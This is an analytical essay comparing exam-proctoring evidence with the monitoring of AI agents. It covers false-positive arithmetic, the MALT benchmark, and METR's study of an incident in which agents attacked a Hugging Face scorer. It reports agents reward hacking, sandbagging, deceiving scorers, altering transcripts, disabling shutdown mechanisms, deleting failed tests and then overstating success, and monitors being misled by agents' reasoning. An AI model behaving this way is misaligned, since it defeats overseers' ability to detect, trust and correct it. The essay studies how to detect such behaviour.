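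Yoder-Himes and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gap in the recordings of 298 students. Apparent cheating, noise and movement did not differ significantly between the groups. Students with darker or medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them, which may explain part of the gap. The sample included only 24 women with darker skin, and the study tested one version of one program from 2020, which can't represent the whole industry. But Burgess and colleagues also found that bar exam software was more likely to flag people with certain skin tones.

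The researchers saw apparent cheating in 12 of the recordings. Respondus had rated 8 of these students low priority for review, 2 medium and 2 high. An instructor who checked only the high-priority students would have checked 13% of the class and seen 2 of the 12 apparent cheaters (17%), hardly better than choosing at random. Including the medium-priority students would have meant checking 18% of the class to see 4 of the 12. Twelve cases are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but they give no reason to think that the students with the most flags were the ones cheating.

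When error rates differ between groups, the same flag can be weaker evidence of cheating in one group than in another. Suppose 2% of students in each of two groups cheat and the software catches half of them. If it flags 10% of honest students in one group and 30% in the other, its precision is about 9% for the first group and 3% for the second. An instructor who sees the same label on a student from each group cannot tell that the flags differ in strength.

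Proctoring companies recommend that students with darker skin put more light on their faces. Yoder-Himes and colleagues accept that this may help the software but object that it reminds students, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently. A better face detector would avoid the problem.

There is less evidence about disability. EFF says that stimming, the repetitive movements common among autistic people, can lead to flags, and that some people with diabetes have been warned that they can't avoid being flagged. Yoder-Himes and colleagues note that people with impaired vision may need to sit at an unusual distance from the screen. These reports don't establish an error rate, and the sample in the Yoder-Himes study included too few disabled students to calculate one.

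Error rates for agent monitors probably vary with the type of work. A security team's agents run commands that look like attacks, so a monitor might flag them often but rarely flag an agent that matches invoices. The developer should measure the false positive rate for each type of work before choosing one threshold for all of them.

### What vendors have said in reply

US senators questioned ExamSoft, ProctorU and Proctorio about such problems. ProctorU replied that it had received fewer than 15 complaints about its facial recognition and had found no evidence of bias. It also said its proctors could distinguish disability-related behaviour from attempts to cheat. Proctorio said it had not verified any case in which monitoring was less accurate because of a student's skin tone, hairstyle or religious dress.

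These answers do not include error rates. ProctorU said it had proctored nearly 6.3 million exams during the pandemic. A student who gets into the exam after moving a lamp may never complain. The weight of Proctorio's statement depends on how thoroughly the company looked. EFF cites a software researcher who found that the face-detection model Proctorio used failed to recognise Black faces more than half the time.

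Proctorio also argued that its software could not make inaccurate determinations of cheating because it made none. The instructor decides whether a student cheated, but a false flag can still cause anxiety and take up time, and it affects whom the instructor investigates.

The clearest improvement was ProctorU's decision to stop selling proctoring without human review. That should keep some false flags from reaching instructors, but we can't tell how many from the decision alone. EFF asked all three companies to publish how many recordings people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. A university could learn from those figures how often flags are upheld, but not how much cheating went unflagged.

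### One million agent runs

Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs, and 100 of them contain a hidden side task. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 other runs, which makes 49,995 false alarms. Only one flag in 626 is correct. At 10 minutes each, checking all the flags would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

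The developer could raise the threshold. The table shows what would happen, assuming the scores of runs with hidden side tasks and honest runs form two bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 199,980 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

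Even at the highest threshold, nine flags in ten are false, and the monitor misses 89 of the 100 real cases. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one false flag per 12,500 honest runs, for half the flags to be correct at the original sensitivity of 80%.

Adding a second check can work much better than raising the threshold. Suppose the developer keeps the 5% false positive rate and sends every flagged run to an independent check, which keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 72 real cases and about 500 false alarms, so about one in eight of the remaining flags is correct. A person could review all of them in about 95 hours. The second check can't recover the 20 cases the monitor missed, because it only receives flagged runs.

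Most of this benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose the second check would flag 1% of honest runs, or 9,999, if it reviewed every run. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it repeats only 1% of the monitor's false alarms. But if both react to the same innocent activity, such as backups, all 9,999 could be among the runs the monitor has already flagged. Similarly, the 10 real cases the second check would miss could all be among the 20 that the monitor missed.

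| Second check | Real cases caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |
| Independent errors | 72 | 500 | 1 in 8 |
| Greatest possible overlap in errors | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |

If the second check used the same model, transcript and prompt as the first, it might flag nearly all 49,995 false alarms again.

Several checks can also miss real misconduct because they make the same mistake. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an incident report in which Anthropic used an AI reviewer on more than 140,000 transcripts. Claude had argued in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, and the reviewer accepted this argument. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. A second reviewer that also read the reasoning could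 easily have made the same mistake.

METR's investigators had similar trouble with the AI systems that helped them study the Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

One remedy is to give one check the whole trajectory and the other only the actions and their results. This suits side tasks that require an action, such as copying a client list, but not sandbagging.

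### AI auditors on METR's transcripts

Real tests of AI monitors often use a false positive rate of 5%. METR (2025) had started using language models to check its evaluations for cheating but had no reliable way to measure how well these models worked, so it built a public test set called MALT. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,014 were honest and 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort an evaluation.

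MALT includes 103 cases of reward hacking in which nobody had told the agent to cheat. METR also looked for spontaneous sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. Claude's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made detection too easy, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of real cases when METR set the false positive rate at 5%. Reading the agent's reasoning helped monitors a lot with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

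In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of METR's original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Again at a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept theirs close to METR's so that the results would be comparable.

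MALT, like Ghosh's study, has a much higher share of misconduct than a developer would expect in ordinary use. About 62% of the human-reviewed transcripts contain a labelled behaviour. An auditor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would have 96% precision on such a set, but only 0.16% if one run in 10,000 contained misconduct. METR warns against treating its label frequencies as base rates, because it searched for bad behaviour and produced much of it on purpose.

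OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of Hall and Thompson's study, reports that auditing at scale would produce 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A reviewer could handle that, since two flags in five would be correct. But with a 5% false positive rate, the auditors would reach this ratio only if roughly 3% to 4% of runs contained misconduct. If one run in 10,000 did, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each catch, even if the auditors caught nearly all misconduct.

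MALT is also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. An auditor that flagged none of its 1,014 reviewed honest runs could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million honest runs. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an auditor would need to process about 30,000 honest runs without a false alarm. MALT has another 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be honest, but METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, so some apparent false alarms would be correct flags.

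Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but they think the same auditors could be extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised far fewer alarms than these tests would suggest. Tarre reports that by March 2026 it had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

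These figures do show that the false positive rate for moderate alerts was tiny. Suppose there were 20 million trajectories. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, OpenAI's monitor would have flagged only about 0.005% of honest runs, a thousandth of the rate in Hall and Thompson's test. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 50 false alarms, few enough for people to check them all.

However, the low alert rate doesn't show that misconduct was rare. The monitor could have caught all the misconduct of at least moderate severity if 1,000 of the 20 million runs contained it, but at most 1% if 100,000 did. The number of alerts is consistent with either case. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

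The absence of top-severity alerts has the same weakness. If the monitor's sensitivity to the worst misconduct was 80%, seeing no alerts would make more than about 4 cases unlikely. If its sensitivity was 1%, there could have been 300.

Other evidence suggests that some kinds of misconduct are much more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from Transluce, which builds tools for analysing agents. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading oversight, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

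A rate of 2% is 400 times as high as 1,000 alerts in 20 million runs, which is 0.005%. The agents were different, and the two organisations may have meant different things by a severe case, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor missed nearly everything. To compare the two rates, a developer would first need to have both monitors score the same runs.

### Estimating prevalence from unreliable flags

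A monitor can be too noisy to judge any single run and still give a good estimate of how many runs contain misconduct. If a share *q* of all runs gets a flag, then

*q* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

A developer who knows *s* and *f* can solve this for the base rate:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 6.5% of 8,600 runs. The developer can correct for the expected false alarms and estimate the base rate of hidden side tasks as (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. The sampling error in this estimate is modest, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 2.7%. But only about a quarter of the flags are correct, so nobody should treat a single flag as a finding.

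This fails when misconduct is very rare. With 100 real cases in a million runs, the monitor flags 5.0075% of runs, and almost all of them are false alarms. If the developer thinks the false positive rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, the estimate is about 1,400 cases instead of 100. If the developer thinks it is 5.1%, the estimate is negative.

Reviewing a random sample of flagged runs is often safer, because the developer doesn't need to know the false positive rate. If 6.5% of runs get flags and careful reviewers find that a quarter of the sampled flags are correct, then about 1.6% of all runs are correctly flagged. Dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives the same estimate of 2%. The developer still needs a good estimate of sensitivity, and one measured on MALT may not apply to other kinds of work.

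Comparing two models is easier when the monitor works equally well on both. Any difference in their flag rates then reflects a difference in how often they misbehave, even if many of the flags are wrong. A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the newer model is harder to monitor, as Astra was.

An exam board could use the same method to estimate how much cheating there is without accusing anybody. It would need to know its software's sensitivity and false positive rate, which California's figures don't provide.

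### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what an extra catch costs. For the same million runs, suppose that a person's review of each flag costs $10, that an undetected hidden side task does $20,000 of damage, and that reviewers recognise every real case they see. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 24 more cases but adds about 40,000 flags, so each extra catch costs about $17,000, which is just worth paying to prevent $20,000 of damage. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% isn't worth it, because it catches only 15 more cases and adds about 150,000 flags, or $100,000 per extra catch.

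The average cost can be misleading because it includes many cheap catches that a higher threshold would also have made. At a false positive rate of 20%, the developer would spend an average of about $21,000 for each case caught, only slightly more than the damage each catch prevents.

If an independent AI check costs 10 cents per flag, running it on all 50,075 flags and having people review the remaining 572 would cost about $11,000, compared with $500,000 for having people review every flag. The check would wrongly dismiss 8 of the 80 side tasks among the flags, which would mean $160,000 of damage, but it would save about $490,000 in review costs. If a missed side task could do millions of dollars of damage, the developer should have people review every flag.

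When an exam board sets its alarm threshold, it has to count the harm that a false flag does to an honest candidate. That harm is greater than the burden on the board's staff, so a board that counts only staff time will set the threshold too low. The board can reduce the harm by reviewing flags before it notifies anyone or delays a score.

A developer or exam board can also set different thresholds for different responses. A fairly low score could trigger another automated check, which uses few resources and doesn't have to be noticeable to an honest candidate. Sending a case to a person should require a higher score, and interrupting an exam or stopping an agent's work should require an even higher one, unless the suspected behavior could cause irreversible harm.

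## Establishing whether a flagged case is real

To turn a flag into a finding, an investigator needs further evidence that is more likely if the accused is guilty than if they are innocent:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if guilty / chance of the evidence if innocent).

Of the accounting firm's 17 flags, 8 were correct and 9 were false, so the odds that any one of them is correct start at 8 to 9. Evidence that is 20 times as likely from a guilty agent as from an innocent one raises those odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. The monitor that scored a million runs raised 625 false flags for each correct one, so the same evidence gives a probability of only 3% for one of its flags. The formula assumes that the new evidence and the flag don't share a source of error, so rereading the faulty log that led to a flag doesn't count as new evidence.

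An investigator should first preserve the whole record, including the parts nobody flagged, because recordings expire and the innocent explanation may lie outside the suspicious moment. Before looking for confirmation, the investigator should list the innocent explanations and what each one predicts. The investigator can then look for a different kind of evidence from what raised the flag, show the accused all the evidence and hear the reply. The decision should come last, under a standard of proof the institution set beforehand.

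### Automatic log entries at Dartmouth

In March 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine charged 17 students with cheating on remote closed-book exams. The New York Times reported in *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) that the charges were based on activity data from Canvas, where professors post assignments and students hand in work. The data seemed to show students opening course materials during exams. According to EFF, the school had reviewed a full year of logs.

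Canvas can record activity on a student's account when the student isn't using it, according to technology experts cited by The Dartmouth, the student newspaper. For example, a course page left open on a phone might keep contacting the server by itself. If this happens during an exam, an administrator reading the log may think the student looked up an answer.

Searching so many logs made such coincidences more likely. Suppose a year of logs covers 2,000 exam sittings by honest students, and 1% of those sittings include an automatic entry for a relevant page. The search would then wrongly flag 20 sittings as cheating.

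The school dismissed seven cases early. In at least one, it told the student that automated processes had probably created the data, according to an email quoted in the newsletter On EdTech. It still pursued the other ten. The Press Herald reported that in April a committee recommended expelling three students and giving seven others lesser sanctions. The Dartmouth reported that the school had expelled three and suspended at least three more, and that others faced failed courses or a repeated year. Students complained that the school had given them incomplete logs, and some said it had coerced them into confessing. A confession made under pressure is weak evidence, because an innocent student who expects to lose may also confess to get a lighter penalty.

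In June the dean, Duane Compton, dismissed all the remaining charges and apologised. He cited further review and new information from the company that supplied the software. EFF reports that the school also cleared the students' transcripts.

The dismissals show that the school had treated ambiguous entries as deliberate acts, though they don't prove that all 17 students were innocent. The school could have tested the innocent explanation by leaving a spare phone logged in to Canvas overnight and reading the log the next morning. It could also have checked whether the accused students' accounts showed similar entries when they had no exam.

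Agent logs can mislead in the same way. If the accounting firm's server runs its own nightly backup under the agent's account, the log may show the agent copying the client list when the backup copied it. The firm should find out which program issued the command before asking why the agent would have done so.

### What typing can show

Someone who composes an essay has to think of ideas, put them into words, type them and judge the result. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) explains how these activities show up in keystroke records. For instance, the pause before the first sentence reflects time spent thinking of something to write. Someone copying a finished text can skip most of this work, so their typing has a different rhythm. In a controlled experiment, a classifier distinguished copying from composing with over 95% accuracy.

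Duolingo's detector measures how long a candidate holds each key and the time between keystrokes. It looks for patterns both within short stretches of typing and across the whole response. Belzak and colleagues put its false positive rate at about 1% before any human review, based on earlier work rather than their own tests.

Typing rhythm doesn't show where a text came from. A candidate who memorised an essay might type much like someone copying one from a phone. People also have different typing habits and keyboards, which is one reason a researcher quoted in Bucknell University's *Bucknell research uses typing patterns to detect AI-assisted academic dishonesty* thinks keystrokes alone can't yet settle a misconduct case.

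A human proctor can add evidence from the video, such as the candidate's eyes returning to the same spot off-screen or a second device on the desk. Duolingo's revised instructions added an outside source to the list of things to look for.

The experiment with fake flags provides an estimate of how much evidence a proctor's agreement adds. Under the old instructions, proctors upheld 50% of the fake flags. Even if they upheld every correct flag, they would uphold flags on candidates who copied only twice as often as flags on honest candidates, so their agreement could at most double the odds of guilt. Under the new instructions, they upheld 29% of the fake flags, so their agreement could multiply the odds by at most about 3.4. If half of the detector's flags were correct, a flag upheld by a proctor would have at most a 67% chance of being correct under the old instructions and 78% under the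 new ones.

Both figures may be too generous, because the fake flags were placed on sessions that had raised no suspicion. Real false alarms involve typing that looks like copying, so proctors may find them harder to reject. A university told only that a case was "confirmed by a human reviewer" would not know how much evidence supported that finding.

### What exam scores can show

Scores are another kind of evidence, and a dispute at Brown University shows how much they can prove. In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a closed-book, take-home midterm. They averaged 96 out of 100, while his earlier midterms, which he considered easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. He then announced that the final would be supervised and in person. After the announcement, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final, and the other 59 averaged about 49. Serrano publicly concluded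 that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. Others suggested that the final was harder, or that supervision had made the students anxious.

Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the 59 students' published pairs of scores. The fall in the average couldn't settle the dispute, because each innocent explanation also predicts a fall. So they checked whether the students who did best on the midterm also tended to do best on the final.

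In their model, a score is a student's command of the material plus the luck of the day. If *σ* is the spread of ability in the class and *τ* is the spread of luck, then

correlation between the two exams = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²).

With a *σ* of 12 points and a *τ* of 7, this gives an expected correlation of 0.75. The maximum score of 100 compresses the best students' scores, which lowers it to about 0.6. A harder final or general anxiety would lower everyone's scores without changing their order much. But the actual correlation was 0.06. Individual score changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100, and they were about twice as spread out as the model predicted.

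Topaz and Bahl then ran a permutation test. They shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times, which destroys any real link between the exams, and calculated the correlation after each shuffle. Most results fell between −0.25 and 0.26, so the real correlation was typical of random pairings. The test would have detected a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict more than 90% of the time, though it would usually have missed a weak one.

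They also simulated classes without cheating, adjusting them to match both real averages to give the innocent explanations the best chance of fitting. None of these classes resembled the real one unless luck accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. But when they simulated two exams that tested unrelated knowledge, still without cheating, up to 41% of the classes resembled the real one.

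So the students' standing on the midterm did not carry over to the final, but the scores don't show why. Either unauthorised help or a final on very different material would explain it. Nor can anyone use the scores to identify or count the students who cheated. One of Topaz and Bahl's models gave a weight of 96.5% to pairs of unrelated scores, but this is not the share of students who cheated, because the same weight averaged 85% in some simulations without cheating.

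Other evidence pointed more directly to AI. Many students had proved one result with the same convoluted argument, and ChatGPT produced that argument when Serrano gave it his questions. This still doesn't establish which students used AI, because an argument can also spread through a study group, and some study partners handed in nearly identical papers. Serrano cancelled the midterm for everyone and raised the weight of the final to 80%. Class-level evidence can support a response like this, though honest students lose a grade they earned. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores alone can't justify punishing anyone.

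For AI developers, evidence about a group of runs is often enough to act on, because every run comes from the same model. If a model cheats in about a third of its runs, the developer has good reason to retrain it, even without knowing which runs those were. But the developer has to know why the model cheats to choose the right kind of retraining.

### Three reasons for the same action

Suppose the accounting firm has confirmed that its agent copied the client list. The agent may have been confused and misread a standing instruction to back up working files. It may have been overeager in pursuing the firm's goal, and made a copy it knew nobody had asked for in case the original changed before it finished the invoices. Or it may have wanted the list for a purpose of its own and left the copying out of its report so that the firm wouldn't find out.

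| Explanation | What the firm would expect to find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The copying stops when the instructions are clear | Clarify the instructions, or improve how the model follows them |
| Overeager pursuit of the user's goal | The copying stops when it no longer helps with the invoices | Train the model to ask before exceeding its task |
| Concealed aim | The copying continues when it is useless for the invoices, and the agent hides it | Stop using the model and search its other runs for the same aim |

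*Why did my model do that* (Aditya and Gerson) gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the code used to monitor it. The bug looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and the two causes need different fixes. Clearer instructions may prevent a mistake, but they won't stop a model with a concealed aim. *Model Incrimination* provides six simulated settings where investigators can practise telling such causes apart. Its method starts with a list of hypotheses.

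Some alarming behaviour has turned out to have less alarming causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often misbehaved in tests because it took the setting for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. That explanation is only partly reassuring, since a model could make the same mistake about a real setting.

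*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of apparent scheming by AI systems in real use, tells its AI classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That rule is sensible for a public count of incidents, though it will miss some real cases. The assumption will become less safe as models improve, because a capable model is less likely to delete the wrong files by accident. A developer deciding whether to leave an agent running should be more suspicious, because pausing an agent does far less harm than suspending an innocent student.

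The Hugging Face incident shows that motives can be mixed. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysts labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on, so confusion about what was allowed doesn't explain it. Their goal of passing the test came from the assignment, but they were also willing to deceive the scorer, and a developer would have to deal with both problems.

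### Experiments on an agent

A developer can test these explanations directly by rerunning the agent with one instruction changed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, recommends varying how direct, ambiguous or contradictory the instructions are.

Suppose the accounting firm runs the same invoices 100 times and the agent copies the client list in 30 of the runs. The firm adds a sentence saying that the list must stay where it is, and the number falls to 2. The agent may have been confused about what was allowed, but it may also have a concealed aim and find copying too risky once the firm has banned it. The firm can then remove the ban and lock the original list, so that the agent doesn't need a copy to protect its work from edits to the list. If the copying stops, overeagerness becomes a more likely explanation.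 The firm should try several wordings of each change, because an agent may respond to some detail of the wording rather than to its meaning.

Investigators can also ask the agent what it did, since Ghosh's agents admitted their cheating when asked for a final report. Investigators can check an admission against the log and should treat an innocent explanation as a new hypothesis to test. As with students, an agent's account of its motive is harder to check than its account of its actions.

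A developer with access to the model's internals can run an activation probe on the agent's answer. In the FAR.AI experiment with a hidden goal, the probe flagged 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials, so a lie was about 31 times as likely to be flagged as an honest denial. If the probe worked equally well on the accounting agent, a flag on its denial would raise the probability that it was lying from 47% to about 97%. For a case flagged by the million-run monitor, the same probe result would raise the probability to only about 5%. The probe may work less well outside the experiment, and an agent that believes its own mistaken account isn't lying.

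A rerun may not repeat the behaviour, even under the same conditions, so a clean rerun is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong in the original run. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 50 reruns, and the developer needs 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

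A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* describes a test in which the first few paragraphs of reasoning largely determined whether a model would cheat. The model cheated in about 80% of the runs that began one way and almost none of those that began the other way. A comment is thin evidence, but it suggests that the developer should rerun the task both from the start and from a saved point just before the suspicious action. Reruns from the start show how often the model gets into that situation, and reruns from the saved point show what it tends to do once it is there.

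Reruns can also fail because the setting has changed. A website may have shut down, or the agent may notice that it is in a reconstruction. The Hugging Face attack would be particularly hard to repeat because it depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages over several days.

### How METR examined the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigators first had to find out whether they had the whole record. OpenAI had originally given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what this search had missed, they took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found it for only a minority of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the activity.

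OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another 6 to an agent in the set, and concluded that these agents had written well over 95% of the messages. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a share as low as about 95%.

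Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They read the full set 12 times, each time looking for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. They explained each passage they picked out and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators checked as much as they could and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI provided the computing credit, worth roughly $400,000, for free.

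The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain.

They also worried that the analysts were too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not plainly call this deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the behaviour. Both analysts were copies of the same model, so the second opinion was not very independent.

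The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the model was partly reporting on its own conduct. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, said the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. These doubts matter more for the investigators' conclusions about motives, which depend on an analyst's judgement of what an agent meant, than for facts such as the number of messages on the board.

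Altered transcripts were another source of doubt. The investigators found small, obvious alterations in at least 96 transcripts, and they think the true number is higher because their search missed some cases they already knew about. A skilful alteration might leave no trace. They thought large undetected changes were unlikely because they would have expected to find medium-sized ones too. They could also compare the transcripts with the message board, and they found no sign that an agent had succeeded in altering the board. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often for technical reasons.

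METR's investigators could not run the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not test their explanations by changing its instructions. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but an investigator can't learn from transcripts alone whether the agents would have attacked under different instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, it could let investigators run it in isolation.

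## Deterring misconduct without teaching concealment

A monitor can prevent misconduct as well as catch it, if people or agents behave better because they think someone is watching. Suppose 50 of the 500 candidates in an exam would cheat if it had no supervision. The exam board announces webcam recording, 30 of the 50 decide not to risk it, and the software flags 5 of the remaining 20. A sensitivity of 25% is poor, yet the number who cheat undetected has fallen from 50 to 15. If monitoring deters a share *d* of would-be cheats and catches a share *s* of the others, then

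share who cheat undetected = (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*).

Planted cases measure *s* but not *d*, because the tester has told the cheaters to cheat. Measuring *d* requires comparing how people behave with and without the monitor. Universities have mostly compared exam scores, assuming that scores fall when fewer people cheat.

### Scores with and without proctoring

Several studies have found that scores fall when online exams are proctored. Alessio and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores*, compared 147 students in several sections of one online course. Nearly half took their tests without proctoring, and the rest had to use proctoring software. The proctored students scored 17 points lower on average (95% interval 14 to 20) and spent much less time on the tests. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, studied two courses that introduced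 webcam recording for high-stakes exams without otherwise changing their structure. Average scores fell in both. *Remote Proctoring*, a study of 261 accounting students, also found significantly lower grades under a remote proctoring service.

Other studies found no such fall. Howard (2020) compared students who took exams online without proctoring, in a testing centre, or under proctoring software, with more than 1,000 in each group on each of three exams. The groups had similar average scores, but the unproctored students took significantly longer. Howard thinks they were probably looking up answers. If so, either looking up answers helped them little or they would otherwise have scored lower than the other groups.

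*Alternative to Proctoring in Introductory Statistics Community College Courses* compared 850 Californian students' scores on two sets of equivalent exams, each with proctored and unproctored versions. Scores did not differ significantly in one set, and students did worse without proctoring in the other. The unproctored exams had other safeguards, so there may have been little cheating for proctoring to prevent.

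Fendler, Beard and Godbey complain that most comparisons of this kind have small samples or designs that researchers put together after the fact. In a before-and-after comparison, for example, the later students may simply be weaker. Even a well-designed comparison gives only the average fall in scores, which mixes several things together:

average fall = share who stop cheating × points that cheating was worth + points lost to anxiety.

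Alessio and colleagues found that scores were 17 points lower with proctoring. If cheating raised a student's score by 34 points and anxiety had no effect, half the class must have stopped cheating. If anxiety lowered everyone's score by 5 points, the share would be about 35%.

Researchers disagree about how much anxiety matters. Woldeab and Brothen (2019) studied 631 students and found that those prone to test anxiety scored lower. They argue in a later paper, *Exploring the Impact* (2024), that proctoring can raise anxiety without materially lowering scores, because a student's general level of anxiety matters more. Students in that study leaned towards agreeing that Proctorio made them anxious, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they took all their exams under Proctorio, so the study can't show how they would have scored without it.

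An exam board could estimate the effect of anxiety by proctoring an exam that allows any kind of help. If the camera lowered scores by 5 points on that exam and by 17 on a closed-book exam, anxiety would probably account for about 5 of the 17.

Unproctored scores can still be informative. Chan and Ahn found that they had a correlation of 0.59 with supervised scores, close to the 0.6 that Topaz and Bahl expected between two exams at Brown taken without cheating. Adding 17 points to everyone's score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this result is consistent with a 17-point fall. An unproctored exam may therefore rank a class reasonably well while exaggerating how much the students know. A handful of cheating students would also barely affect the correlation.

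### Is proctoring a placebo?

Bergmans and colleagues concluded from their experiment at Twente that online proctoring is like a placebo, in that it has some effect because people think it works or might work. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, but most of the students believed that proctoring would deter cheating.

The experiment recorded students' opinions about deterrence in a mock exam with no grade at stake, so it didn't test that claim. The comparison with a placebo is also inexact, because exam software blocks other websites and makes a cheat keep notes out of the camera's view, which is a nuisance even to someone who knows nobody will watch the recording. To isolate the effect of belief, a university could give some students software that looked the same but blocked and recorded nothing. If their scores fell as much as those of students with the working version, the placebo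 claim would be right.

Deterrence can wear off if it depends on candidates overestimating the chance of detection. Suppose a candidate would cheat if she thought that chance was below 10%. Software that catches 2% of cheats will deter her as long as she thinks it catches 20%. Once a few friends have cheated and got away with it, she may lower her estimate. The Twente study covered only one exam, so it can't show whether this happens.

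### Warnings and outside examiners

Some of the better evidence on deterrence comes from experiments that didn't involve exam software. In 2015 Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues reported experiments with 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 people doing paid tasks online. They measured cheating directly instead of relying on scores or confessions. Honour codes made little difference, but a stern warning about the consequences roughly halved the cheating. That supports part of the placebo argument, since a warning can't detect cheating. The experiments don't show how long people would keep believing a warning that nobody enforced.

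Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco studied Italian national school tests in which some classes had an external examiner in the room. The proportion of correct answers was 5.5% to 8.5% lower in those classes than in schools with no examiner. It was also slightly lower in other classes at the same schools. Pupils in these other classes had no stranger in the room to make them nervous, so less cheating explains their lower scores better than anxiety does.

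Romania combined cameras in its school-leaving exam with credible threats to punish students and teachers. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut found that this reduced fraud and made results a better guide to ability, but also widened the gap between poor students and the rest. An exam board that tightens supervision should therefore check which students lose marks, as well as how many do.

### Why skilled cheats remain

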